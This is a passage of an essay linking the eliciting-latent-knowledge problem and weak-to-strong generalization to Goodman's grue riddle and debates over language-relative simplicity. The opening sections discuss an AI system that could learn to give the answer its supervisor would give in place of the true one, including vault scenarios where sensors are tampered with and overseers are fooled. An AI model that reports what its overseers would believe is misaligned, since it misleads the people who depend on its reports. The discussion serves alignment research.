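# Is the truth simpler than what the supervisor would say? Simplicity relative to a representation, from grue to neural networks

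## Two rules that fit the same labels

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. The program, or learner, adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the labels, and its developers then use it on cases that have no labels. The labels come from a supervisor, who is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Supervisors make mistakes. An engineer who labels code as correct or faulty, for example, will pass some code that contains a subtle bug. A learner that has matched the engineer's labels may have learned either of two rules: give the correct answer to each question, or give the answer the engineer would give. The two rules agree wherever the engineer is right, which can include every case anyone has checked.

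Some AI safety researchers hope that the learner will end up with the correct rule because that rule is simpler. But which of two rules is simpler can depend on the language used to state them. Philosophers of science have discussed this problem since the mid-twentieth century, and mathematicians met it again when they tried to measure complexity by the length of computer programs.

### The diamond in the vault

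*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets the problem in a vault that holds a diamond, along with many sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's observations and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The owner judges from the forecast whether the diamond is safe. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner has to rely on the predicted picture, which would look just as good if the sequence ended with a fake on the pedestal or with someone interfering with the camera.

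A predictor that correctly forecasts the picture in a case of tampering must somehow reflect the tampering in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and training it on a person's answers. The training set contains only scenes that a person can judge with confidence. In these scenes a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering with the sensors is obvious to the person watching, so every label is correct. The difficulty begins later, when a much stronger system runs the vault and can tamper in ways that no viewer would notice.

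Under the truth rule, T, the answer to "Is the diamond there?" is yes exactly when the diamond is there. Under the supervisor rule, S, the answer is yes exactly when the person watching the camera would say it is there. The disagreement predicate, D, is true of a case when T and S give different answers, which happens in the vault when the picture misleads the person.

| What happens | What the person sees | T | S | Does D hold? | In the training set? |
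|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | A diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photograph of a diamond | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | A diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
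| A thief feeds old footage to the camera and takes the diamond | A diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A prankster feeds the camera footage of an empty room | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | No |

D is narrower than tampering. The taped photograph is tampering, but it doesn't fool the person, so T and S still agree. D also covers errors in both directions, as the prankster's footage shows. The two rules give the same answer on every scene in the training set, so a learner that follows S scores exactly as well as one that follows T. The standard procedure for training neural networks is gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which rule gradient descent would find. They add that any mistake in the labels would favour S, because S reproduces the mistake.

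Two rules can also fit the same labels outside the vault example. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines whether language models learn what is true or what sounds true. The models are first given claims for which the two match, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, which is false and sounds false. They are then tested on claims for which the two differ, such as the true but odd-sounding claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year. Further pre-training did not steadily improve the models' ability to distinguish what is true from what sounds true.

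### What the labels leave open

Evidence underdetermines a belief when it fits both that belief and its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and several other combinations. Similarly, the labels from the vault rule out "always answer yes" but fit both T and S.

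More than two rules fit the labels. Suppose that the six scenes in the table were the only ones possible, and that the learner has labels for the first three. A rule is then any assignment of yes or no to each of the six scenes. The labels fix three answers and leave three free, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit, including T and S. On each unlabelled scene, four of the eight rules give yes and four give no. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by the same kind of counting. With *n* possible cases, *k* possible labels and *m* cases already labelled, *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit the data, and on any unlabelled case exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of them give each possible label. So if we only count the rules that fit, the data carry no information about the unlabelled cases.

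A learner therefore needs something besides data. One form this can take is a prior, the weight that a learner gives each rule before it sees any examples. If the learner revises its weights by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then

P(T | labels) / P(S | labels) = [P(labels | T) / P(labels | S)] × [P(T) / P(S)]

Both rules predict every label in the training set with certainty, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and training leaves the odds between T and S unchanged. A learner that starts at three to one in favour of S stays there, whether it sees ten undeceptive scenes or ten million. A prior that spreads its weight equally over all possible rules doesn't help either because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a learner with that prior never generalises. On a scene without a label, it still gives every answer the same probability as at the start.

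Many learners have no explicit prior. The broader term is inductive bias, which covers whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses an established distinction between two forms of it. A restriction bias makes some rules unavailable to the learner. For example, if the learner in the vault received only the picture, it could not follow T, because a real diamond and a fake one can produce identical pictures. A preference bias leaves the rules available and ranks them. Preference bias matters more for large neural networks because they can represent so many rules. The paper describes an experiment in which standard image-recognition networks fitted even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Given the right inputs, such a network can probably represent both T and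 S, so the training procedure has to determine which one it learns.

It can do so without anybody planning it. In linear regression with at least as many input features as data points, many settings of the weights can fit the data exactly. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, provably arrives at the one with the smallest norm, which is roughly the one whose weights are smallest overall. This preference comes from how the procedure updates the weights and isn't written anywhere in the program.

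*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. It concerns an evaluator who rewards any answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess, and who makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator and so follows S. For example, when an engineer labels code, even labels that are all right do not determine whether the learner will predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not say how likely it is. Indifference is also a strong condition, and on the evidence of the regression case, gradient descent does not obviously meet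 it. Anyone who expects correct labels alone to produce T is relying on training to favor T over S.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that richer data are insufficient without some regulariser (an added penalty that steers training towards certain solutions) or inductive bias that favours the truth. They look for ways to get a label from a scene where D holds, since a single one would separate the two rules. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then supply the labels. These labels would be right in some scenes where an ordinary viewer goes wrong, so S as defined above would no longer fit them. They would still fit a close relative of S, which answers as a viewer would who checks for every trick that a human operator could have thought of. This rule fails once the AI exploits some piece of physics that no person knows. AI assistance that taught people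 more about the world would extend the range of scenes they could label correctly, but the labels would still fit the answers of an even better-informed imaginary viewer.

### A student stronger than its supervisor

If developers only wanted a cheap copy of the supervisor, S would be enough. The choice between the rules matters when the learner is supposed to do better than its supervisor, as it will be if people try to train systems whose work they cannot check.

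Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study that position with existing models. At OpenAI they let a small language model play the part of the human supervisor and a large one the part of the more capable student. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on the small model's labels, and trained another copy of it on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

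(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A student that followed S exactly would give the same answers as the supervisor and score 0. A score of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as the copy did with correct ones.

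When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Any recovery is surprising, because here the labels contain errors and S fits them better than T does. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the task well from its earlier training, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge. They also warn that these results may be too optimistic about future systems. Their students may have had no existing features for imitating a small language model, whereas more advanced systems will probably have prominent representations of how people behave, which might make S much easier to learn.

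Later work has not settled how widely such results apply. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two human researchers spent a week on the problem with a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team, then recovered 97%. When Anthropic applied the team's most effective method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training set-up, it found no statistically significant gain. Theorists also disagree about the cause. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several existing explanations of where a helpful inductive bias might come from: the student has greater capacity than its teacher, its training includes heavier or different regularisation, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

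### The claim that the truth is simpler

Simplicity is the most natural candidate for a bias that would favour T. In a blog post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the hope that there is some simple way to translate an AI system's model of the world into honest answers, and that training will find it. From years of conversations, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected some strategy to make sufficiently capable models generalise this way. In the vault example, T seems simpler because it needs the location of the diamond, whereas S needs a model of what a person notices in a picture, knows about cameras and would conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents a version of this argument as a contrast between two kinds of question-answering component, and gives a counterexample.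 Christiano's post also gives a reason for doubt, which is that a system that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to produce S, but may have to build the translation needed for T from scratch.

Early evidence on the general idea is mixed. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were haphazard, the models with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct version, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the main experiments showed no preference for the truth, which matters here because a supervisor's mistakes often have a pattern.

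Testing whether T is simpler than S requires a definition of "simpler". Ebtekar and colleagues show why this is hard to define with a puzzle in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 19-hour clock. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to guess where it sends 0. Nearly everybody guesses f(x) = x, which gives 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations equally well, since the added product is zero at each of them, and it gives 9. Counting the functions in each one's family doesn't favor the first, because there are 19² = 361 straight lines and also 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². A preference for low powers of x would pick out the first, but it fails badly for other functions that look simple, such as the one that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten.

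Measuring simplicity by description length does not get around this, because the length depends on the description language. Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in a language that gives the most probable rules the shortest names. A rule with prior probability 1/2 then gets a name one bit long, and a rule with probability 1/1,024 gets one of ten bits. If S is the first rule and T is the second, a learner that prefers the simpler rule chooses S. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise find that, in statistics, the advice to prefer the simpler model has no definite meaning until someone fixes an encoding. Experience alone cannot supply the right encoding either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that working out from past problems which bias to use is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

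So the claim about T is incomplete until we specify a representation, the set of primitives the learner uses to express its rules. A primitive is a term or feature that the representation does not define in terms of others. If the primitives include the positions of objects in the room, T is short and S is long. If they include the viewer's verdict but not the positions of objects, S is a single word, and T may need a long account of how a picture can mislead. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of such a reversal in the 1950s, using the colour green and an invented alternative he called "grue".

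## Grue, bleen and the exchange of primitive words

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and most people take this as evidence that the next one will be green too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman asked why the evidence should support that prediction and not a rival one. To make the question precise, he invented a second property that all the examined emeralds also have.

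### Goodman's definitions

The definitions of grue and bleen depend on a future moment *t*, such as the start of 2050. An object is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. An object is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

An emerald in a museum today is therefore grue. In 2060 it will still be green, and still grue because someone examined it before *t*. An emerald that miners first dig up in 2060 is grue only if it is blue. So someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects the ones still underground in 2050 to be blue.

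Under Goodman's definition, a grue object does not have to change colour. A common misreading counts an object as grue at a given moment if it is green then and the moment falls before *t*, or if it is blue then and the moment falls after *t*. Any emerald that stays grue in this sense, including the one in the museum, turns blue as 2050 begins. The natural objection that gemstones do not change colour for no reason applies only to this misreading.

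Grue looks like an artificial compound with a date hidden in it. Goodman's answer was that green looks just the same to someone who starts from the other pair of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives both sets of definitions, which come to this:

| If green and blue are primitive | If grue and bleen are primitive |
|---|---|
| **Grue:** examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue | **Green:** examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen |
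| **Bleen:** examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green | **Blue:** examined before *t* and bleen, or not examined before *t* and grue |

Swapping green with grue and blue with bleen throughout the left-hand column produces the right-hand column. The form of the definitions therefore doesn't determine which pair is primitive. Yet nearly everyone agrees that green is projectible and grue is not. A word is projectible if its observed instances support applying it to new cases.

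The symmetry is easier to see with exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Consider only objects that are green or blue. Let G be 1 if the object is green, let L (for "late") be 1 if nobody examines it before *t*, and let U be 1 if it is grue.

| Object | G (green) | L (late) | U (grue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green stone, in a museum today | 1 | 0 | 1 |
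| Blue stone, in a museum today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green stone, first examined in 2060 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue stone, first examined in 2060 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row U = G ⊕ L, so grue is green with the answer flipped for late objects. Flipping the same answers again restores the original, so U ⊕ L = G ⊕ L ⊕ L = G, and green is grue with the answer flipped for late objects. The restriction to green and blue objects is necessary because a ruby first examined in 2060 is not green, and flipping that answer would wrongly make it grue.

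### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Goodman used the example against formal theories of confirmation, but the same symmetry is also a problem for the idea that we can use simplicity to choose between the two hypotheses.

1. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
2. When the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, we should choose the simpler one.
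3. The simpler hypothesis is the one whose predicate has the shorter definition in primitive terms.
4. Either pair of words, green and blue or grue and bleen, can serve as primitive.
5. So simplicity alone does not favour green.

With green and blue as primitives, "green" takes one term to express. "Grue" takes four, because its definition uses green, blue and two mentions of being examined before *t*. With grue and bleen as primitives, the counts are reversed. The choice matters because the two hypotheses contradict each other about every emerald not examined before *t*.

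This conclusion leaves open that something other than simplicity favours green, so it is narrower than the claim that green and grue are equally well supported. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, points out that philosophers knew long before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. On Norton's account, what was new was Goodman's answer to an obvious repair of enumerative induction, the rule that lets "some As are B" confirm "all As are B" for any A and B. Under this rule, if B is "grue", the green emeralds of the past confirm that future ones will be blue. The repair is to ban predicates whose definitions mention a time, but for a speaker who starts with grue and bleen, that ban would exclude green.

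### Whether grue depends on a date

Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein, in *On the New Riddle of Induction* (1960), argued that the two pairs are not interchangeable, because grue depends on time in a way that green does not, whichever words a person learns first. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* describes their test. Mr Green and Mr Grue each receive two black-and-white pictures of the same patch of grass, one from before *t* and one from after. Mr Green is asked to paint the grass green and uses green paint on both. Mr Grue is asked to paint it grue and has to use green on the earlier picture and blue on the later one. It seems that only Mr Grue needs to know the dates.

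Goodman replied the same year, in *Positionality and Pictures*, that they had not shown this. Each pair of words can be defined from the other, so anyone who can tell which objects are green and which are blue can also tell which are grue and which are bleen.

The test has another weakness. Shirley (1981), in *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle*, argues that Barker and Achinstein misread the definition of grue, which makes their arguments irrelevant to it. If someone examined this patch of grass before *t* and found it green, then it is grue, and it remains both grue and green afterwards. Painting it grue therefore requires green paint in both pictures. Mr Grue would need blue paint only if grue things changed colour.

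A better test would use two different patches, one of them first examined after *t*, and a version of the objection survives it. *Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008), a discussion on a philosophy blog, includes the argument that having a word as a primitive does not give a speaker a special power to detect what it applies to. If Mr Grue could tell by looking whether a stone was grue or bleen, we could show him a stone that looks green to us, and his answer would reveal whether anyone had examined it before *t*, which nobody can learn just by looking at a stone.

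The equation for exclusive-or explains why. Since U = G ⊕ L, L = G ⊕ U, so anyone who knows whether a stone is green and whether it is grue can work out whether it is late. But this equation treats G and U alike. If there were people who could see grue directly, they could make the same argument about us, and our reports of green would be the magical ones. Such people are ruled out because a green stone reflects the same light whether or not anyone has examined it before, and human eyes respond to the light. So the objection finds a difference between green and grue, but the difference comes from physics and physiology. To use it in the argument from simplicity, we would have to add a rule that primitives must be properties an observer can detect without further information.

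Some good predicates depend on time or place, so this dependence isn't enough to rule a predicate out. *Projectibility* mentions the property of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang, which cosmologists can use in good hypotheses. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the everyday example of the predicate "at home". While he was a graduate student, it picked out three different addresses in turn, but one could still reliably predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. Aristotelian physicists held for centuries that lifeless objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it. They were wrong, but it took Newton and others to discover that the same laws hold in both places.

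### Rewriting the rest of science

Green and grue have the same status only if we consider their definitions and ignore everything else we know. Norton's main example of what else we know is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including their colour. No such fact holds for the grue-like versions of those properties. A green emerald from 2030 will match a green one first examined in 2060, but two grue emeralds from those years will not match.

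A defender of the symmetry can answer that "match" is one of our words too, and that a speaker of the other language would use a version of it on which the two grue emeralds match and the two green ones don't. The defender can give the same answer about the frequency of light, the behaviour of prisms and whatever else anyone brings up, and will eventually have rewritten the whole of science.

Norton accepts this possibility and argues that it defeats the riddle. When two complete descriptions have exactly the same form, they may be two ways of describing the same facts. Physicists regularly meet such cases. In Newton's theory, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the motion of any planet, because the motion depends only on differences in potential. Norton does not claim that descriptions with the same form must describe the same facts, but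 any factual difference would have to lie outside both descriptions, and if they cover everything we can express, nobody could state it.

Norton found no simple way to carry the exchange of green and blue through all of physics, so he illustrates the point with a related change. Suppose that at *t* every length and every duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light keeps its numerical value because it is a length divided by a time. Planck's constant does too, because it has the units of mass times length squared divided by time, and ½ × 2² ÷ 2 = 1. If we leave gravity aside, all the laws of physics keep their form and their numbers. An emerald that used to reflect green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But every clock runs at half its old speed, and every prism and colour sample has changed to match, so no measurement would reveal the difference.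 Norton concludes that "the emeralds stayed green" and "the emeralds turned infrared" describe one world in different units, much as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres are the same length. It is therefore harmless that past observations support both statements equally.

If the rewriting is partial, some facts still distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction can use them. If the rewriting is complete, there may be no disagreement left for a theory of induction to settle. Norton grants that bare enumerative induction still fails, because it cannot use any further facts. A simplicity rule that compares only the lengths of definitions fails for the same reason.

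Norton's argument also makes it harder to treat grue and bleen as primitive. Exchanging the words in a single sentence makes it no longer, but each law of optics that mentions green then needs an extra clause about *t*. These clauses seem to restore green's advantage only because the rest of the science is still in our vocabulary; a complete translation would be exactly as long as the original. Rather than try to show that our vocabulary is the right one, Norton asks how we know that gems of one type share a colour, and answers that we learned this by further inductions in gemology and chemistry.

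### A theorem about evidence and language

It is tempting to think that enough of these further facts would eventually settle the matter by themselves. Titelbaum proves a theorem against this. It concerns the idea that a body of evidence *e* can objectively favour one hypothesis, *h*₁, over another, *h*₂, whoever is doing the reasoning. The theorem uses these conditions:

- **Antisymmetry.** If *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂, it does not also favour *h*₂ over *h*₁.
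- **Language independence.** Favouring depends on what the hypotheses and the evidence mean, so restating them in another language makes no difference.
- **Substantivity.** In at least one case *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂ even though the three are logically independent, so that any combination of true and false among them is possible.
- **Identical treatment of predicates.** Suppose that, in some language rich enough to express the relevant structure, exchanging predicates turns *h*₁ into *h*₂ and *h*₂ into *h*₁ but leaves the meaning of *e* unchanged. Then *e* favours neither.

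Titelbaum shows that, given antisymmetry and language independence, substantivity contradicts the identical treatment of predicates. The languages in the proof have finitely many names and predicates and no words such as "all" or "some", and their basic sentences are logically independent. The proof also assumes that there is always another independent property, such as whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place.

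Titelbaum gives an example of ordinary favouring that can also show how the proof works. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, and the evidence is that its number is between 1 and 5. Intuitively, this evidence favours "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd (1, 3 and 5) and only two are between 4 and 7 (4 and 5).

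Now suppose that someone also tosses a coin, and that we count "4 with heads" and "4 with tails" as separate outcomes. We exchange 1 with "4 with heads", 3 with "4 with tails", and 6 with 9, and leave the other numbers alone. This turns the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into "4 with heads", "4 with tails", 5, 7 and 6, which are the numbers from 4 to 7. The same exchange turns them back into the odd numbers. The evidence still covers exactly the outcomes from 1 to 5.

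All that remains is to find a language in which this exchange amounts to swapping two predicates, F and G:

| F | G | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 with heads, 4 with tails, 6 |
| No | Yes | 1, 3, 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 2, 5, 7 |

Two more predicates distinguish the outcomes within each row and describe both outcomes in each exchanged pair the same way. Four yes-or-no predicates allow sixteen combinations, of which the table uses nine. We can fill the other seven by dividing 8 and 10, which belong to neither hypothesis nor to the evidence, into seven pieces. In this language, exchanging F and G exchanges "odd" and "between 4 and 7". If the evidence favoured "odd" over "between 4 and 7" under a relation that treated F and G identically, it would also have to favour "between 4 and 7" over "odd", which antisymmetry forbids.

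"4 with heads" may be only half as likely as 1, which would make the exchange unfair. But that judgment relies on a view about which outcomes are equally likely, and the fact that the number lies between 1 and 5 does not supply one. Adding to *e* that someone shook the urn thoroughly would not help, because Titelbaum could repeat the construction for the enlarged evidence unless it settled the question by logic alone. On his view, evidence rules out some possible worlds but does not rank the rest.

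The same point applies to Norton's facts about gems, which could go into *e* along with everything else we have observed. "Odd" and "between 4 and 7" keep their ordinary meanings throughout the proof, and a draw of 9 makes one hypothesis true and the other false, so here the two hypotheses cannot be one fact in different words.

In the usual complaint about underdetermination, a critic answers someone's hypothesis by making up a rival. Under Titelbaum's theorem, the defender of objective favouring may choose both hypotheses, and the evidence alone still favours neither. The hypotheses need not be logically independent, because Titelbaum's weaker conditions allow ones that exclude each other, including pairs that both entail the evidence. "Green" and "grue" are such a pair if we apply them to a finite list of emeralds and fix which emeralds people examine before *t*. T and S are another, since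 both entail every label in the training set.

Titelbaum thinks the best objection to the result is that his languages are too simple. They can describe a finite list of emeralds but cannot state a law about all emeralds, and perhaps evidence favours some hypotheses over others only when the evidence has a richer structure. He replies that anyone who objects this way must accept that creatures with only simple observations have no evidence for any prediction beyond what logic guarantees. The restriction applies only to the hypotheses and the evidence. The method for comparing them can be arbitrarily sophisticated, and Titelbaum explicitly allows it to search for the simplest theory that fits the data. So replacing the count of primitive terms with a subtler measure of simplicity would not rescue the argument for green, unless the new measure already favoured some properties over others.

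A reasoner might hope to discover the right properties by starting with a rough list and adjusting it against judgements about what the evidence supports until the two agree. Suppose one person starts with green on the list, another starts with grue, and their starting points otherwise match. Titelbaum proves as a corollary that if both reach the same correct verdicts, the procedure itself must treat green and grue differently.

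Titelbaum concludes that favouring beyond strict logic is best understood as relative to a fourth item besides the evidence and the two hypotheses, such as a prior or a native language. He accepts that two people with the same evidence but different priors could then disagree without either being unreasonable. Others have looked for a fourth item that is the same for everyone, such as a list of natural properties, while Goodman himself relied on a word's record of use in past predictions.

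## Attempts to prefer green without choosing a language

Goodman's own answer to his riddle relies on past usage. People have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue", so "green" is, in his term, better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but disagree about new cases, his rule is to keep the one with the better entrenched predicate. Dorst remarks in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2014) that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this solution.

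We can test any such reply by giving it to someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen. If that person applies it and still prefers green, the reply does not depend on our choice of words.

### Past use and inborn similarity

Entrenchment fails this test. In a community that had made its predictions with "grue" for centuries, Goodman's rule would select grue. Counting only successful predictions would not help, because as long as *t* lies in the future, every emerald that was found to be green, as predicted, was also grue. The rule therefore has to count how often people used a word in predictions, whether or not those predictions succeeded.

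Goodman could accept this, since he wanted an accurate general account of which hypotheses people treat as confirmed and did not promise that those hypotheses would come true. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that entrenchment falls short even as a description. It is unclear whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. Taken literally, the rule would also have scientists keep adding exceptions to an old theory when a simple and accurate new one was available.

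The American philosopher W. V. Quine appealed to biology instead. He argued that people are born with standards of similarity by which two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, and that they project the properties that group similar things together. Natural selection explains why these standards work, since creatures with misleading ones tended to die before reproducing.

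Quine's evolutionary account assumes that standards which suited the past will suit the future. If *t* is the start of 2050, natural selection had no chance to remove a tendency to project grue, because ancestors with that tendency would have made the same predictions as ancestors without it, unless carrying a built-in date was itself a disadvantage. Creatures born with grue-like standards could give the same evolutionary account of themselves. The account explains why human beings project green, but it gives those creatures no reason to change. Inborn standards also cover only part of science. Scorzato makes this point against the related idea that some hypotheses are innate, noting that nobody is born with the concept of a quark, yet physicists use it very successfully.

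### Natural properties and convex regions

David Lewis held that some properties are natural whatever anyone says or perceives. He needed them for his account of laws of nature, on which the laws are the axioms of the true theory that best combines simplicity with strength. A stronger theory is one that rules out more possibilities. Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, describes the problem that led Lewis to natural properties. For any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in a world where the theory holds and to nothing in any other world. A theory whose only axiom is "everything is F" then rules out the same possibilities as the original. If F is an acceptable primitive, every theory can be made this simple.

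Lewis proposed comparing the simplicity of theories only after stating them in words for perfectly natural properties. He expected physics to identify these properties, such as mass and charge, so green is probably not one of them. But a definition of green in those terms would presumably be shorter than a definition of grue, which would have to add a date.

This reply passes the test if natural properties exist. A grue speaker who had the list of natural properties could translate it into grue and bleen, and would then find green simpler too. But nobody has the list, and a grue speaker may believe that grue is on it. Wheeler recounts a story by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which scientists have an excellent theory stated in terms of natural properties, and a newcomer produces a simpler and more informative theory that uses different basic kinds. Van Fraassen asks how anyone could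 call this "an evil day for science". The scientists would adopt the new theory, and they could not tell from their work that they had moved away from the natural properties.

Barry Loewer suggested dropping the list and letting scientists choose their vocabulary along with their final theory. They would compare pairs, each made up of a language and the best theory in it, and keep the best pair. Wheeler objects that this comparison needs a standard that works across languages, which is what was missing in the first place.

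Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed a geometric test in 1990. He treats properties as regions in a space whose axes are qualities such as hue, and calls a property natural if its region is convex, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

To apply the test to grue, we can plot stones by the date when someone first examines them and the wavelength of light they reflect. We count 450 to 500 nanometres as blue and 500 to 550 as green, and set *t* at the start of 2050. A stone first examined in 2048 that reflects light at 540 nanometres is green, so it is grue. A stone first examined in 2060 that reflects light at 460 nanometres is blue, so it is also grue. A stone first examined in 2051 that reflects light at 520 nanometres lies a quarter of the way along the line from the first to the second. It is green but was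 first examined after *t*, so it is not grue. Grue is therefore not convex, whereas green is, because it fills a straight band across all dates.

A grue speaker can draw the space differently, keeping the dates but replacing wavelength with a quantity that equals the wavelength for stones examined before *t* and 1,000 minus the wavelength for all others. The stone from 2060 moves to 540, level with the one from 2048, and the stone from 2051 moves to 480. On these axes grue fills a straight band and green breaks into two pieces. Convexity therefore favours green only if we have already chosen the axes. Gärdenfors takes his axes from human perception, which relies on Quine's assumption again.

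Scorzato, who builds on Gärdenfors's work, finds convexity both too strict and too lenient as a test of which laws to project. It is too strict because physics relies on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, for which the choice of geometry is arbitrary. A crude law with a long list of exceptions can still pass the test, because all the properties it uses can be convex.

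### Counting adjustable parameters

Other replies try to find a quantity that stays the same under translation. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed one in 1994 for the problem of drawing a curve through scattered data points. They measured the simplicity of a family of curves by the number of its adjustable parameters, the numbers that we set by looking at the data. Straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, have two. Parabolas, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², have three and can follow the data more closely, but some of what they follow is random error. A theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gives the rate at which to trade one against the other:

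estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the data, so it measures fit.

Scott De Vito objected in 1997 that the number of parameters can change when we describe the same hypothesis differently, and that Goodman's riddle is a case of this. For example, we can rewrite the straight lines *y* = *a* + *bx* as *y* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂) + *bx*, which has three letters to adjust instead of two. We can also use a single number by interleaving the digits of *a* and *b*, so that 0.2751 stands for *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.71. If simplicity is a count of symbols, Forster and Sober need some prior way to choose between descriptions, and De Vito concluded that they had replaced one problem with another.

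Forster replied that "number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that does not depend on language. When we pick the curve in a family that best fits the data, its fit to those data overstates how well it will fit new data from the same source. Under the theorem's conditions, the average overstatement in log-likelihood is two for the straight lines. This average depends on which curves belong to the family and what probabilities they give to the data. Adding a letter or interleaving digits changes neither, so the average overstatement is still two.

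Akaike's theorem answers the charge that the penalty for adjustable parameters is arbitrary, but it does not select green. Straight lines have two adjustable parameters, and so does a family of bent lines that follow *y* = *a* + *bx* up to *x* = 10 and *y* = *a* + *b*(20 − *x*) after that. If all the data lie below 10, the two families fit equally well and receive the same penalty, yet at *x* = 15 one predicts *a* + 15*b* and the other *a* + 5*b*. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" also tie, because they fit the observed emeralds equally well and neither has any adjustable parameters. The theorem is also about new data from the same source as the old, while Goodman's question is about emeralds outside the range anyone has sampled.

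### The fewest changes of mind

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, compares methods of inquiry by how they perform, rather than measuring hypotheses. In his version of the riddle, an investigator examines one emerald at each step and then states a conjecture about all of them. For each number *n*, "grue(*n*)" means green before step *n* and blue from step *n* onwards. The investigator knows that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(*n*) for some *n*.

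Schulte sets three requirements for a method:
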